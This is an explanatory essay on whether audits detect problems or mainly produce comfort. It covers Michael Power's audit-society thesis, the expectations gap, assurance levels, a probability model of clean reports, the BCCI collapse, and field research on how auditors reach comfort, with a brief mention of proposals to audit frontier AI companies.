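# The audit society: do audits find problems or produce comfort?

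## What an audit is, and when a clean report should reassure

An audit is an examination of an organisation's claims, records, systems or conduct by someone other than the people responsible for them, and it ends in a report. In the most familiar kind, an accounting firm checks a company's annual accounts and gives an opinion on whether they present its finances fairly. Over the past half-century, governments, customers and campaigners have extended auditing to hospitals, universities, factory emissions, suppliers' working conditions and, lately, the companies that build artificial intelligence. Scholars have disagreed since the 1990s about what audits achieve. The accounting scholar Michael Power argued then that audits often reassure people but do much less to uncover problems. His critics reply that audits catch and prevent more than he allowed.

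### Who takes part, and why anyone wants an audit

Every audit involves three parties. The auditee is the person or organisation under examination, the auditor does the examining, and a third group, such as shareholders, lenders, regulators, patients or customers, relies on the report. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose standards auditors use in more than 130 jurisdictions, calls them the responsible party, the practitioner and the intended users in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), its general standard for checking things other than historical accounts. ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, explains in *The five elements* that an engagement meets the international framework only if at least one intended user is someone other than the responsible party. If a shop owner hires an accountant to find out why stock keeps vanishing,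 and nobody else reads the findings, the accountant is providing advice rather than an audit. The job starts to look like an audit if a bank will rely on the accountant's conclusion when deciding to lend.

Economists explain the demand for audits with the principal-agent problem. A principal (such as a shareholder) entrusts money or a task to an agent (such as a manager) and cannot watch what the agent does with it. The agent knows far more about the business and may gain by making it look better than it is. The agent also writes the accounts, so someone independent has to check them. Honest agents have reason to want audits too, because a lender who cannot tell true figures from false ones will charge every borrower for the risk.

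The case for auditing AI companies uses almost the same reasoning. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that publishing more information is not enough by itself for outsiders to judge how far to trust the most capable AI systems and their makers, because many of the details that matter are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. The paper proposes that auditors see those details and give everyone else "justified confidence". This literature calls that assurance, meaning confidence in a claim based on evidence that someone has checked.

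The auditor is also an agent whom the principal cannot watch. Shareholders do not see which tests the audit team skipped or which doubts it dismissed. The auditee also often picks and pays the auditor. Researchers changed this arrangement in an experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India, and it had large effects on what the auditors reported.

### Audit, inspection and evaluation

Inspection, evaluation and audit overlap, and people use the words loosely. An inspector looks directly at a thing or a place, usually for a public authority that can enter the premises and order changes. An evaluator measures how well something performs, and may well work for the organisation being evaluated. An auditor starts with a claim the auditee has made, or a standard it must meet, and tells outsiders whether the evidence supports the claim or shows that the standard is met.

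In a restaurant chain, an inspector measures the temperature of the fridge. An evaluator compares rates of food poisoning before and after a new training course. An auditor takes the chain's statement that every kitchen records its fridge temperatures and throws out spoiled stock, and checks it against the logs, the bins and what the cooks say. A good auditor may also measure the fridge temperature, because an auditor who reads only the logs learns only whether the kitchens keep them.

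In AI, "evaluation" usually means a test of a model's abilities or behaviour. Brundage and colleagues think such tests are necessary but not sufficient, because harm also depends on a company's hardware, security and decision-making, and can come from a model that the company uses internally and never releases. They use "audit" to mean an assessment that includes these tests and also covers the organisation.

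### Reasonable and limited assurance

The IAASB recognises two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives an opinion that the information meets the criteria in all material respects. ("Material" means large or important enough to influence the people who rely on the information.) For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and accepts more risk. The auditor may rely on questioning staff and looking for unusual patterns in the figures, examining fewer items and perhaps using quarterly instead of monthly data. The conclusion is worded negatively, stating that nothing has come to the auditor's attention to suggest that the information is materially wrong.

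Someone who has looked at very little can truthfully write that sentence. The IAASB requires the work to raise readers' confidence to a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential", but limited assurance can lie anywhere from that minimum to just short of reasonable assurance. Because the same wording covers such a wide range, the IAASB also requires the auditor to summarise the procedures. It does not ask for the level of assurance as a number, since it considers that level a matter for professional judgement and not ordinarily quantifiable.

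*Auditing Standard ASA 240* (2025), the Australian Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's (AUASB) version of the new international standard on fraud, describes even the higher grade, reasonable assurance, as "high, but not absolute". One reason is that auditors test samples. Suppose one invoice in a hundred is false and the auditor draws 60 at random. The chance that the sample contains at least one false invoice is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%. If one in twenty is false, the chance rises to about 95%. These figures equal the chance of detection only if the auditor recognises a false invoice on sight, and a competent fraudster will have worked hard to make false invoices look real.

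### The expectations gap

Most people who rely on audits have never heard of these distinctions. The expectations gap is the difference between what the public thinks an audit checks and what auditors do, and fraud is the standard example.

The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA) traces the phrase "expectation gap" to a 1974 paper by Carl Liggio, a lawyer at the accounting firm Arthur Young. For *Closing the expectation gap in audit* (2019), it surveyed 11,000 members of the public in 11 countries. An auditor's role is to give an opinion on whether the accounts are true and fair and free of material mistakes, but only 34% of respondents picked that description, and only 25% in the UK. About 35% expected auditors always to detect and report any fraud, and 55% agreed that if auditors did their job as they should, companies would not fail.

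Auditors take on a much narrower responsibility for fraud. Under the AUASB text, they must plan and perform the audit to obtain reasonable assurance that the financial report as a whole is free from material misstatement due to fraud. A clerk who steals $40,000 from a company with a billion in revenue may never make its accounts materially wrong. Management and the board keep primary responsibility for preventing and detecting fraud. The AUASB also warns of an "unavoidable risk" that a properly conducted audit will miss some material misstatements. That risk is greater for fraud than for honest error, and greater still when managers commit the fraud, because they can alter the records and override the controls that would stop anyone else.

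This order of difficulty is a problem because fraud by owners and executives causes the largest losses. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' study of 2,402 cases in which people defrauded their own organisations, found a median loss of $475,000 when owners or executives were responsible and $50,000 when ordinary employees were. Of the victim organisations, 83% had external audits of their financial statements. Yet in the study's breakdown of losses by how each fraud was first detected, 341 cases came to light through a tip and 37 through external auditors.

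McGowan and McNeal (2024) argue in *Fighting Fraud* that the system is working when external auditors catch only a small share of frauds, which was 3% in the 2024 edition of ACFE's report. They see external auditors as the last line of defence, so a much higher share would mean that companies had neglected their own controls. Anyone who shares the public's view of auditing will instead take such low numbers as proof of failure. McGowan works for the Center for Audit Quality, a body of the American audit profession, and McNeal works for ACFE. They add that organisations with external audits lost 52% less to fraud and caught it twice as fast, but audited organisations probably have other safeguards too, which may explain part of the difference.

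Neither reading shows how good auditors are at finding fraud. The sample contains only frauds that somebody discovered, and many of those are thefts too small for an audit of the accounts to target. A detection rate is the probability that an audit reports a problem when there is one, and a share of discovered frauds doesn't measure that.

Public ignorance explains only part of the gap. ACCA defines the gap more broadly, dividing it into what people misunderstand about audits, what auditors fail to do although their standards require it, and what the public would like them to do in future. It concedes that some in the profession have used the public's misunderstanding as an excuse to resist change. Power goes further, claiming that the gap is useful to both sides. Standard-setters have made modest changes. The IAASB consulted on the gap in *Fraud and Going Concern in an Audit of Financial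 Statements* ("going concern" refers to a company's ability to stay in business), and then rewrote its fraud standard. Its fact sheet, *The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025), cites several high-profile corporate failures and changing public expectations among the reasons. The new standard sets out the auditor's duties before management's and makes clear that the inherent limits of an audit do not excuse thin evidence. It applies to accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026.

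### Detecting, deterring and comforting

An audit can detect problems, which is what most people suppose it is for, and it can also deter them. The AUASB describes deterrence as persuading people not to commit fraud "because of the likelihood of detection and punishment". Would-be fraudsters judge that likelihood before the auditor arrives, so deterrence depends on what they believe it to be. An audit with a fearsome reputation may therefore deter fraud well even if the auditors are mediocre, at least until people learn this.

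Audits also produce comfort, the feeling among auditors or those who rely on them that things are in order, whether or not the evidence supports it. Comfort is not bad in itself. A pension fund with shares in two thousand companies cannot send someone to count the stock in each, and if competent auditors have done the counting, its managers' comfort is warranted. If the auditors merely copied the company's own figures, the managers will feel just as reassured, without good reason. Unwarranted comfort can be worse than none, because it may stop a lender from asking awkward questions.

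How much comfort a clean report (one that records no serious problem) can justify is a question of probability. Call the chance that the auditee has a problem, before anyone audits it, p. Call the detection rate d. Let f be the false-alarm rate, the probability that the audit reports a problem when there is none. An auditee ends up with both a problem and a clean report with probability p(1 − d). It ends up with no problem and a clean report with probability (1 − p)(1 − f). The chance that a problem exists despite a clean report is therefore the first of these divided by their sum:

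p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose 200 of 1,000 organisations have a serious problem (p = 20%), and auditors never raise a false alarm (f = 0).

| Detection rate (d) | Problems reported | Problems missed | Clean reports | Chance of a problem despite a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 180 | 20 | 820 | 2.4% |
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 900 | 11.1% |
| 10% | 20 | 180 | 980 | 18.4% |

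With the strong audit, a clean report lowers the chance of trouble from 20% to about 2.4%. With the weak one, it lowers the chance only to about 18.4%, so the reader learns almost nothing. The two reports may be worded identically. The weak auditors also issue more clean reports, and auditees are unlikely to object.

False alarms make matters slightly worse. If d and f are both 10%, the auditor is as likely to object to a sound organisation as to one with a problem, and a clean report leaves the chance of a problem at exactly 20%. The result also depends on how common problems are to begin with. Where only 2% of organisations have one, a clean report from the weak audit leaves a chance of 1.8%, lower than the strong audit achieved above. Readers can rightly feel comfortable about such an organisation, but mainly because the auditees are honest and hardly at all because of the audit.

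Accountants reason in a similar way. The IAASB divides the risk of a wrong conclusion into inherent risk (how prone the information is to error or fraud), control risk (the chance that the auditee's controls fail to catch it) and detection risk (the chance that the auditor's procedures also miss it). The first two together correspond to p, and the last to 1 − d. The auditor can directly influence only detection risk. But the IAASB treats assessing these risks as a matter of judgement rather than precise measurement, and readers of an audit report seldom see a figure for any of them.

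Researchers have occasionally been able to estimate these rates. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (2023), by economists at Toronto, Berkeley and Chicago, uses the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, after which its former clients came under unusual scrutiny and existing frauds were more likely to surface. The economists infer that only a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times, and that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in any year, with a 95% interval of 7% to 14%. Putting 10% and one third into the formula, and assuming no false alarms, gives a chance of about 6.9% that a company is committing fraud when nobody has caught it. That third includes frauds exposed by journalists, employees and regulators as well as auditors, so a clean audit report alone should lower a reader's estimate of the chance of fraud by less than this.

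Deterrence lowers p, the share of organisations with a problem. Suppose that fear of an audit with a 50% detection rate reduces the number of organisations with a problem from 200 in 1,000 to 50. The auditors then report 25 problems instead of 100, and the chance that an organisation with a clean report has a problem falls from 11.1% to 2.6%. Judged by its findings, the audit looks less productive, even though it has prevented 150 problems. An audit that deters every problem finds nothing, and so does one that misses every problem, so telling them apart requires an independent measure of how many problems there were.

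The detection rate depends on both an auditor's ability to find a problem and their willingness to report it. If auditors find 90% of problems but report only half of what they find, their detection rate is 45%, and with p at 20% there is a 12% chance that a problem exists despite a clean report. Even if they found every problem, reporting only half would still leave that chance at 11%.

Power and his critics are arguing about whether audits in practice have a high enough d, or lower p enough, to justify the comfort people take from a clean report, and whether outsiders could tell if they didn't. The answer probably differs between kinds of audit, depending on who chooses and pays the auditor, what the auditor examines, what they may see and publish, and what happens when they find or miss a problem.

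## Power's argument that audits mainly produce comfort

Power first made his case in *The Audit Explosion* (1994), a pamphlet for the London think tank Demos, and expanded it into a book, *The Audit Society* (1997). By then British organisations were ordering medical, teaching, technology, environmental and value-for-money audits, as well as financial ones. In the book, Power asked why a society would invest so heavily in checking. He thought that evidence that checking works had played very little part, and most of his argument is an attempt to explain how auditing could spread and prosper whether or not it found anything.

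### Why auditing grew in 1980s Britain

Power gives three overlapping causes. One was new public management, which meant running public services more like private businesses. Margaret Thatcher's governments contracted services out, gave managers their own budgets and targets, and later moved parts of the civil service into agencies at arm's length from ministers. A minister who no longer runs a service still has to answer for it, and so needs a way to monitor it from a distance. LSE, the London university where Power teaches, describes this as a shift from direct to indirect governance. In 1983 the Audit Commission began to oversee the auditing of local councils in England and Wales, and Parliament created the National Audit Office to audit central government. Besides checking the books, both bodies examined economy, efficiency and effectiveness, which roughly mean buying cheaply, getting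 a lot from what is bought, and achieving what the money was for.

Another cause was a wider demand that people in authority account for themselves. Taxpayers wanted to know what their money bought, and patients and parents wanted more than a professional's word that a hospital or school was good. Politicians often made these demands on the public's behalf. The demands were hard to resist because a doctor or lecturer who objected to checks seemed to have something to hide.

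Quality assurance, the remaining cause, came from manufacturing. It means managing a process so that it produces good products, instead of inspecting finished products and discarding the bad ones. In 1979 the British Standards Institution published BS 5750, which became the basis for the international ISO 9000 standards in 1987. To get a certificate, a firm writes down its procedures, follows them and keeps records to prove it. The standards do not specify how good the product must be. Sceptics joked that a company could get a certificate for concrete lifejackets if it made every one to the documented specification. Because the standards contained little about any particular product, hospitals, universities and council departments could adopt the same approach, which gave auditors quality systems to examine.

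All this explains why politicians and managers wanted auditing, but it doesn't show that the audits were bad, because a government can adopt a sound method just because it is fashionable. Power's criticism depends on his account of what the auditors then did.

### Control of control

A nineteenth-century financial auditor might check a large share of a small company's transactions, and many people regarded catching fraud as a main purpose of the job. As companies grew, that much checking became too expensive. Long before the 1980s, auditors had begun to test samples and to ask whether the company's internal controls, such as a rule that two people must sign each payment, were good enough to rely on. Power calls this the control of control, because the auditor checks the organisation's own system for checking its work. He argues that the new audits of the 1980s and 1990s extended this approach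 to fields where it was much less closely connected to anything the public cared about.

In the restaurant chain described earlier, an auditor of the control system need not open a fridge, or even read many of the temperature logs. It may be enough that head office has a written policy on fridge temperatures, a manager reviews the logs each month and a committee receives the review. Britain's university heads set up an Academic Audit Unit on similar lines in 1990. Its auditors visited universities and examined each one's arrangements for checking that its teaching was good, but they did not judge the teaching itself.

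Auditors have decent reasons for working this way. They visit for a few days a year and could not sit through every lecture, while a control system runs all the time. If the system works as its owners describe, checking it may be the best use of an auditor's time.

It is hard for an auditor to know whether a control system works. Two hospitals might have the same system for reporting errors. In one, staff use it and it catches eight dangerous errors in ten. In the other, staff mostly fill in the forms before an audit, and it catches two in ten. Both hospitals can produce the same manual and flowchart, and perhaps very similar committee minutes. An auditor can tell them apart only by finding some real errors and checking whether the system caught them. That means examining the medical work itself, which requires time and medical knowledge, and an auditor may have little of either.

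### Making work auditable

Power argues that most work does not naturally come in a form that suits auditors, so people have to make it auditable by creating records, measures and written procedures to compare with a standard. Work is therefore auditable partly because of auditing itself. LSE, summarising his research, says that organisations introduced measures so that auditors would have something to audit.

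Value-for-money audits are a good example. A council can easily count its care workers' visits to elderly people and work out what each visit costs. Finding out whether the visits keep people well and out of hospital is much harder, since that takes years and many other things affect the answer. An auditor who has to report on effectiveness will be tempted to settle for the number of visits. If managers know this, they have a reason to arrange shorter visits.

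Power saw something similar in his own profession. From 1986, British funding bodies graded university departments on their research and distributed money according to the grades. The grading was meant to measure research, but it also changed what researchers did. Academics shifted from books towards articles in prestigious journals. They earned little credit for editing, organising conferences or reviewing manuscripts, although journals depend on reviewers.

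Sometimes other experts make a claim auditable. In 1988 the food company Rank Hovis McDougall included a value for its own brands in its balance sheet. Nobody could observe that value directly, but consultants had a method for calculating it, and an auditor could check that they had followed the method. Power uses brand valuation to argue that whether a claim can be audited depends on people agreeing on an acceptable procedure. They may agree well before anyone knows whether the procedure gives the right answer.

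### Ritual and decoupling

Power uses "ritual" in his book's subtitle, *Rituals of Verification*, to mean a procedure that matters to people because someone has performed it in the accepted way, apart from any practical result it may have. A graduation ceremony teaches students nothing, but employers and parents treat them differently afterwards. Likewise, whether someone has carried out an audit depends on whether they followed the steps, such as planning the work and documenting tests, and not on whether they missed a fraud or correctly guessed that the accounts were false. A procedure can be a ritual in this sense and also find problems.

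Power's argument draws on an older theory from sociology. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) asked why so many organisations have similar departments, programmes and formal rules. They thought the usual explanation, that these help to coordinate complicated work, was only part of the reason. Law, professional training and public opinion establish certain arrangements as the proper and rational way to run an organisation. Organisations that adopt them gain legitimacy, money and a better chance of survival, whether or not the arrangements improve their work. Meyer and Rowan call beliefs in the rationality of these arrangements myths, because people take them for granted without checking whether they hold in a particular case.

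Adopting these arrangements causes trouble because general rules fit particular jobs badly. A government curriculum, for example, may be wrong for the pupils in a given class. If managers monitored the work closely and forced it to match the official structure, they would mostly produce a public record of how badly the two fit. So organisations decouple, keeping the formal procedures for outsiders to see while the actual work goes on separately. Managers delegate the work to professionals and leave them alone. Goals become vague, and data on results become scarce. In Meyer and Rowan's examples, hospitals treat patients instead of curing them, and schools produce students instead of learning. Meyer and Rowan expect less decoupling where outsiders can easily judge the product. Customers and governments can inspect and discredit a car more easily than a high-school graduate.

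Meyer and Rowan predict that organisations whose formal structure differs from their actual work will try to keep inspection and evaluation to a minimum, because an inspector might find the gap. Whatever inspection remains, they will try to make ceremonial. Meyer and Rowan add that accrediting agencies, trustees and government bodies often cooperate by accepting credentials and vague goals at face value, since this is easier and more stable than checking.

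Meyer and Rowan expected organisations to avoid inspection, while Power described a period in which they accepted more and more of it. The two accounts are compatible if the new auditors did not examine the work closely, and auditors of control systems often don't. Once the public expects every respectable organisation to have audits, an audit becomes one more formal structure that a hospital can adopt and decouple from its work. The hospital can appoint a quality officer to handle the auditors while the doctors carry on as before.

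A decoupled organisation can still do good work. Meyer and Rowan take no position on whether such organisations are less effective overall, but they think people in them often act in good faith and solve problems informally, in ways the official rules would not allow. A clean report on a decoupled hospital's procedures is therefore poor evidence of how well it treats patients.

Power describes a second way for audits to go wrong, which he calls colonisation. The audit changes the work itself for the worse, as when academics stop doing useful things that the assessors don't count. He treats decoupling and colonisation as extremes, with most real cases in between. This makes his theory hard to test, because he can describe an audit that leaves the work unchanged as decoupled and one that changes it as colonising. Evidence against him would have to show that audits improved the work, by a measure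 that the auditees could not simply have learned to satisfy.

### Who gains from the expectations gap

In his book, Power argues that expectations of audits "live uneasily with their operational capabilities". He thinks this mismatch helps to sustain the market for auditing rather than destroy it.

Auditors gain work, fees and prestige when the public expects a lot from audits. If everyone believed that audits rarely catch fraud by top managers, fewer people would demand them in new fields. When a company fails, however, auditors want their duties read narrowly. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), Britain's House of Lords read them that way, ruling that the auditors of a public company generally owe no duty of care to investors who rely on its accounts when deciding to buy shares. The public could therefore take broad comfort from an audit even though the auditor accepted only narrow liability.

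Regulators and politicians gain too. Requiring an audit shows that they have acted and costs far less than employing their own inspectors, and the auditee usually pays. The public feels that somebody is keeping order. This arrangement can last without a conspiracy, as long as each group does reasonably well out of it and none would benefit much from publishing a detection rate.

The gap between what the public expects of audits and what audits do also harms auditors, which weakens this part of Power's argument. Disappointed investors sue, newspapers blame auditors for frauds that an ordinary audit was never likely to catch, and the profession has spent decades trying to correct the public's beliefs. Auditors may benefit from a modest gap, but a very wide one hurts them, and Power does not show at what point the harm outweighs the benefit.

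### Trusting the fact of an audit

Audits can also make people less curious. A buyer choosing a supplier will often ask whether it has a quality certificate, but not what the auditor looked at or found. Company audit reports of the time encouraged this, since most consisted of a few standard paragraphs from which a reader could learn little more than that an audit had taken place and the auditor had not objected. Power argues that people then rely on the fact that an audit happened instead of on what it found. In principle the report should give shareholders or citizens something to argue about with the people in charge, but it often ends the discussion.

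Power also argues that relying on audits still requires trust. Governments called for audits partly because they no longer took professionals at their word. But a minister who relies on auditors because he distrusts doctors is trusting the auditors, who may know less about medicine. If he begins to doubt the auditors, the natural next step is to have them audited too. The checking has to stop somewhere, and whoever does the last check is taken on trust. Power wanted people to choose that stopping point deliberately, after asking who was competent and who had reason to be honest.

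### Surviving failure: the collapse of BCCI

Power argues that even spectacular failures rarely end misplaced comfort in audits, because people treat each failure as an isolated case. They blame a careless auditor or unusually wicked managers without questioning auditing in general, and then propose more auditing, or a larger role for auditors, as the remedy.

The case of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), which the Bank of England closed in July 1991, only partly fits Power's argument. In a parliamentary debate (Hansard, 1992), the Treasury minister Anthony Nelson called BCCI the largest and most wide-ranging fraud in banking history, affecting tens of thousands of depositors in more than 60 countries. The group had two main banks, one incorporated in Luxembourg and the other in the Cayman Islands, and did little business in either place. For its first 15 years, it divided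 its auditing between Price Waterhouse and Ernst & Whinney, so that neither firm saw the whole group. Managers invented loans, left deposits off the books, and colluded with major customers who sent the auditors false confirmations.

Many of the people involved with BCCI took comfort from one another. Its chief financial officer, Masihur Rahman, testified that he could not see the underlying loan files and had treated the auditors as his eyes and ears. The auditors relied partly on documents that other managers and customers had falsified. The Bank of England relied on the auditors and on the authorities in Luxembourg. Defending the Bank of England's decisions about BCCI in 1979, Nelson told MPs that BCCI had been profitable, that Luxembourg was not complaining and that the auditors "were not qualifying the reports", meaning they had recorded no reservations. A depositor could reasonably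 assume that a bank was safe if it had official permission to take deposits and two large firms of auditors.

The auditors did notice problems. Price Waterhouse found very large losses in 1985 and accepted BCCI's explanation that they came from commodities trading. In later years it told the bank's directors about extremely poor practices, including inadequate records, but it did not tell regulators until early 1990. That April it signed the 1989 accounts as true and fair, on the understanding that the government of Abu Dhabi would cover the losses and that everyone involved would work to restructure the bank. The accounts dealt with those losses in a single footnote. The people who knew had a serious reason to keep quiet, because an alarming audit report might have started a run and destroyed the bank they were trying to save. Meanwhile, depositors who did not know about the losses kept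 paying in money.

After the collapse, Thomas Bingham, a senior judge, led the official inquiry. According to Hansard, his main proposal on auditors was a statutory duty to report relevant information to the Bank of England. The government agreed and planned a similar duty for the auditors of building societies, financial services companies and insurers. The professional bodies welcomed it. Although auditors had missed or failed to report the worst fraud in banking history, they gained a larger role in regulation.

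Blame for the audits themselves took much longer to settle, and was very narrow. The trade magazine Accountancy Age reported in *BCCI: auditor hit with £1m in fines and costs* that, nearly 15 years after the closure, the profession's Joint Disciplinary Scheme had fined Price Waterhouse £150,000, with £825,000 in costs. The offence was that the firm's Cayman office had given BCCI clean reports for 1987, 1988 and 1989 although the accounts did not properly disclose BCCI's relationship with another Cayman group, ICIC. In the same article, the firm's chairman replied that Price Waterhouse had been deceived, and cited Bingham's remark: "I rather doubt if other auditors, similarly placed, would have acted very differently."

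He said this to defend the firm, but what it implies about auditing is much more worrying than the fine. If most competent auditors would have done the same, the problem was the limits of what an audit of such a bank could achieve, and punishing one firm over one disclosure would not fix that.

Other parts of the story count against Power. A Price Waterhouse report delivered in June 1991 led the Bank of England to conclude that BCCI's accounting records had completely failed, and BCCI was closed within weeks. Nelson said that the full enormity of the fraud began to emerge only after one firm had taken over the auditing worldwide and regulators had begun to work together. Requiring auditors to report to the regulator was also a sensible response to a case in which the auditor had found serious problems and told only the directors. Bingham thought the most important lesson was to outlaw banking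 groups whose structure prevents supervisors from seeing how they do business. Besides more auditing, the remedy included new legal powers and more on-site examination by the Bank of England.

Even if everyone were entirely honest, known audit failures alone would not show how often audits find problems. Suppose 1,000 organisations have been audited, and 60 of those with clean reports later turn out to have had serious problems. If 200 of the 1,000 had problems to begin with, auditors caught at most 140, a detection rate no better than 70%. But a defender of auditing can say that 600 had problems and auditors missed only 60, a detection rate of 90%. The 60 known failures are consistent with both estimates. Whether people trust or distrust audits, they can therefore easily discount the cases that count against their view.

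### What Power does and does not claim

Power argues that institutional pressures push audits towards comfort and away from critique. This is a more careful claim than the slogan it is often reduced to, that audits are a sham. Auditees want clean reports, auditors want to keep their work, and regulators want to show that someone has checked. Some auditors resist these pressures. Power also accepts that people need to check on one another, particularly when the stakes are high and they have little other reason for trust. He objects to a society that spends so much on shallow checking that it neglects other ways of finding out what is going on.

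Power gives reasons to expect that the detection rate is low and that outsiders won't learn how low it is. He does not estimate the rate for any kind of audit, or measure how many people behave better because they expect an audit. His evidence is mainly official documents, policy history and cases. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) lists critics' objections to his work, including that he chose his cases by their outcome and identified no underlying mechanism. He has tried to supply that mechanism with a model of the audit trail.

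### Two styles of control, and the alternatives

In *The Audit Explosion* Power contrasts two styles of control, which he labels A and B.

| | Style A | Style B |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Numbers, often a single one | Descriptions and judgements, from several angles |
| Who checks | Outside bodies, working from a distance | People within the organisation, on the spot |
| When they check | Once the work is finished | While the work is going on |
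| How they treat staff | With little trust and firm discipline | With more trust and freedom to decide |
| Who has a say | Private experts | The public, in open discussion |

A school under Style A sends its exam results to an outside agency, which ranks it at the end of the year. Under Style B, teachers sit in on one another's lessons, discuss what they saw that week, and explain the school's choices to parents at open meetings. Real organisations mix the two. Power complained that British governments had committed so heavily to Style A that they were forgetting how to use Style B, or even how to combine them.

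Power wanted to shift the balance towards checks by peers who understand the work and can talk to the people doing it while there is still time to change something. He did not propose abolishing audits. He wanted reports to start public discussion, and governments to evaluate auditing, including its side effects, before extending it. He hoped organisations could then spend more on doing good work and less on policing it.

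Power develops these proposals much less than his criticism. Peers who know the work also know one another, and may prefer to avoid a quarrel. Style B also needs people to answer questions honestly, which makes BCCI a difficult case for it. According to Hansard, Bingham concluded that the Bank of England's traditional techniques had on the whole served the community well, but that a different approach was needed where trust and frankness were lacking. He wanted supervisors to be more inquisitive and more alert to signs of fraud. Large outside firms had also audited BCCI for years, so its depositors had some of both styles of control, and neither protected them in time.

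## How auditors and auditees come to accept the result

Power's argument is about whole societies, and it doesn't explain how an individual auditor decides that a set of accounts is good enough. An auditor who has tested 60 invoices could always test 600, and auditing standards leave the amount of evidence largely to professional judgement. Brian Pentland, an American researcher who studies organisations, watched auditors at work to try to find out how they make this decision. Much of the later research on audit teams starts from his paper, *Getting comfortable with the numbers* (1993).

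### Pentland's field study

Pentland did fieldwork with two audit teams from large accounting firms and noticed that they talked about evidence in terms of feelings. They said they were or weren't yet comfortable with a number, and in the end they often relied on "gut feel". Being comfortable roughly means being willing to stop working on a figure and sign off on it, without being certain that it is right. An auditor can be comfortable with a slightly wrong figure if the error is too small to matter. They can also be uncomfortable with a figure that agrees with every document if the explanation for it seems odd.

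Suppose a company reports that its customers owe it £4 million. A junior auditor writes to 40 of them, and 31 confirm what they owe. She checks later bank statements for payments from the other nine and finds them for eight. The finance director tells her that the ninth customer always pays late. She could ask for proof that the goods were delivered, or she could write down the explanation, initial the sheet and move on. No standard settles which she should do, so her choice depends a good deal on how convincing she finds the explanation.

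A more senior colleague then reads her sheet and initials it, a manager reviews the senior's work, and a partner signs the audit opinion, probably without seeing any of the 40 letters. Each of them takes comfort from the work and apparent confidence of the person below, and investors take comfort from the partner's signature. Pentland used the sociologist Randall Collins's theory of interaction rituals to explain how comfort passes from one person to the next. Collins thought that people who concentrate on a task together come away with a shared confidence, which they attach to symbols and carry into their next encounter. In an audit, the symbols are ticks, initials and signatures. On this view, the public's trust in company accounts depends on thousands of small exchanges like the one about the ninth customer.

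A partner with 20 years' experience who reviews the work may spot a problem that a junior missed. But reviewers mostly see what juniors wrote down, so the partner's experience doesn't help if a junior keeps her doubts about a customer to herself. If a junior has an 80% chance of noticing a problem and an 80% chance of recording what she notices, and her reviewers have an 80% chance of pursuing what she recorded, the team will act on the problem only about 51% of the time.

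Pentland watched only two audit teams and had no independent way to check whether the numbers they grew comfortable with were right, so his study describes how auditors arrive at an opinion but can't show whether their comfort was justified. Later researchers have done their fieldwork overwhelmingly in Canada, Britain and the United States, according to a European Accounting Association call for papers.

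### Discomfort and fear

Carrington and Catasus (2007) studied comfort by asking 20 seniors (the auditors who run the daily work of an audit) what made them uncomfortable. They borrowed a nursing theory that treats comfort partly as relief from particular pains. An auditor begins with several discomforts, such as a missing contract or an evasive manager, and works to relieve them. She reaches a state of comfort when she decides she has relieved enough of them, even if some remain.

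How much evidence is enough depends on who else becomes involved. An audit senior might be satisfied with a land valuation until a partner starts asking about it, and then need a second valuer's opinion. A demanding partner can therefore raise the standard of evidence without any change in the written rules, and a complacent one can presumably lower it.

In *Fear and risk in the audit process*, Guénin-Paracini, Malsch and Marché Paillé (2014) studied 44 professionals in the French branch of a large audit firm. They concluded that auditors are afraid for most of an audit and feel comfortable only at the end, which is much less comfort than Pentland's title would suggest. According to *Fear and Auditing*, an article from Smith School of Business, where Malsch works, auditors fear getting something wrong and can never be sure that they have taken account of everything. The firm's managers and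 staff cultivated fear, through formal and informal techniques, because it kept people vigilant and made them push themselves harder.

Saying that audits produce comfort does not have to mean that auditors are lazy. A frightened auditor is more likely to ask for proof that a ninth customer received the goods. If auditors become comfortable by investigating their worries until the evidence removes them, then seeking comfort is a way of finding problems.

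It also means that if almost every team feels comfortable by the time it signs, outsiders cannot use that comfort to tell sound accounts from false ones. They would need to know what happened earlier, for instance whether the auditors' worries led them to errors that the company then corrected.

### Whether comfort follows the evidence

Auditors' feelings would be a good guide if discomfort arose mainly where something was wrong, and if only good evidence could remove it. *The Gut Instinct Gives You Direction and then You Follow it* offers some support for the first condition, drawing on 49 interviews with auditors at the British offices of the Big Four accounting firms. Their scepticism often began as discomfort in dealings with people, which then guided a slower and more deliberate search for evidence. But interviews probably make intuition seem more reliable than it is, because auditors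 will remember the hunches that proved right better than the ones that led nowhere, and they can't describe the frauds that never made them uneasy.

The second condition looks shakier. The University of Florida (2025) describes research showing that young auditors are anxious about following up on their instincts, and that experienced managers know it. In an experiment, managers who were deliberately misreporting were more likely to be uncooperative. They correctly expected this to discourage scrutiny, even though it was a red flag. In these cases the auditor's discomfort is justified, but she doesn't act on it because asking a difficult person more questions is also unpleasant. She detects less because she is unwilling to press further, and better technical training would not do much to change that.

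Managers can also be too helpful. Many companies hire former auditors into their accounting departments, where they become the main contacts for the junior staff who come to audit them. Daoust and Malsch, who interviewed 36 of these former auditors, explain in an article for Smith School of Business that their influence matters because if junior auditors fail to collect what they need, or make biased judgements, the file will be deficient and more experienced auditors will have nothing to review. Former auditors used to prepare such files, so they know what a reassuring one looks like. This speeds up the audit of an honest company, but a dishonest company would find the knowledge just as useful.

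Auditors under time pressure may stop testing before they have enough evidence. Carrington and Catasus cite a survey from the late 1970s in which half of 1,526 members of the American accountants' institute admitted to signing off on audit steps they had not carried out, without noting the omission. The main reason they gave was pressure to meet time budgets. Later researchers repeatedly found the same thing. Auditors also under-report their hours, because they believe that keeping to the budget will earn them a better appraisal. If a job takes 100 hours and the team records 80, next year's team may well get a budget of 80. A reviewer can't tell from the initials whether a test was done or skipped, and so is equally reassured either way.

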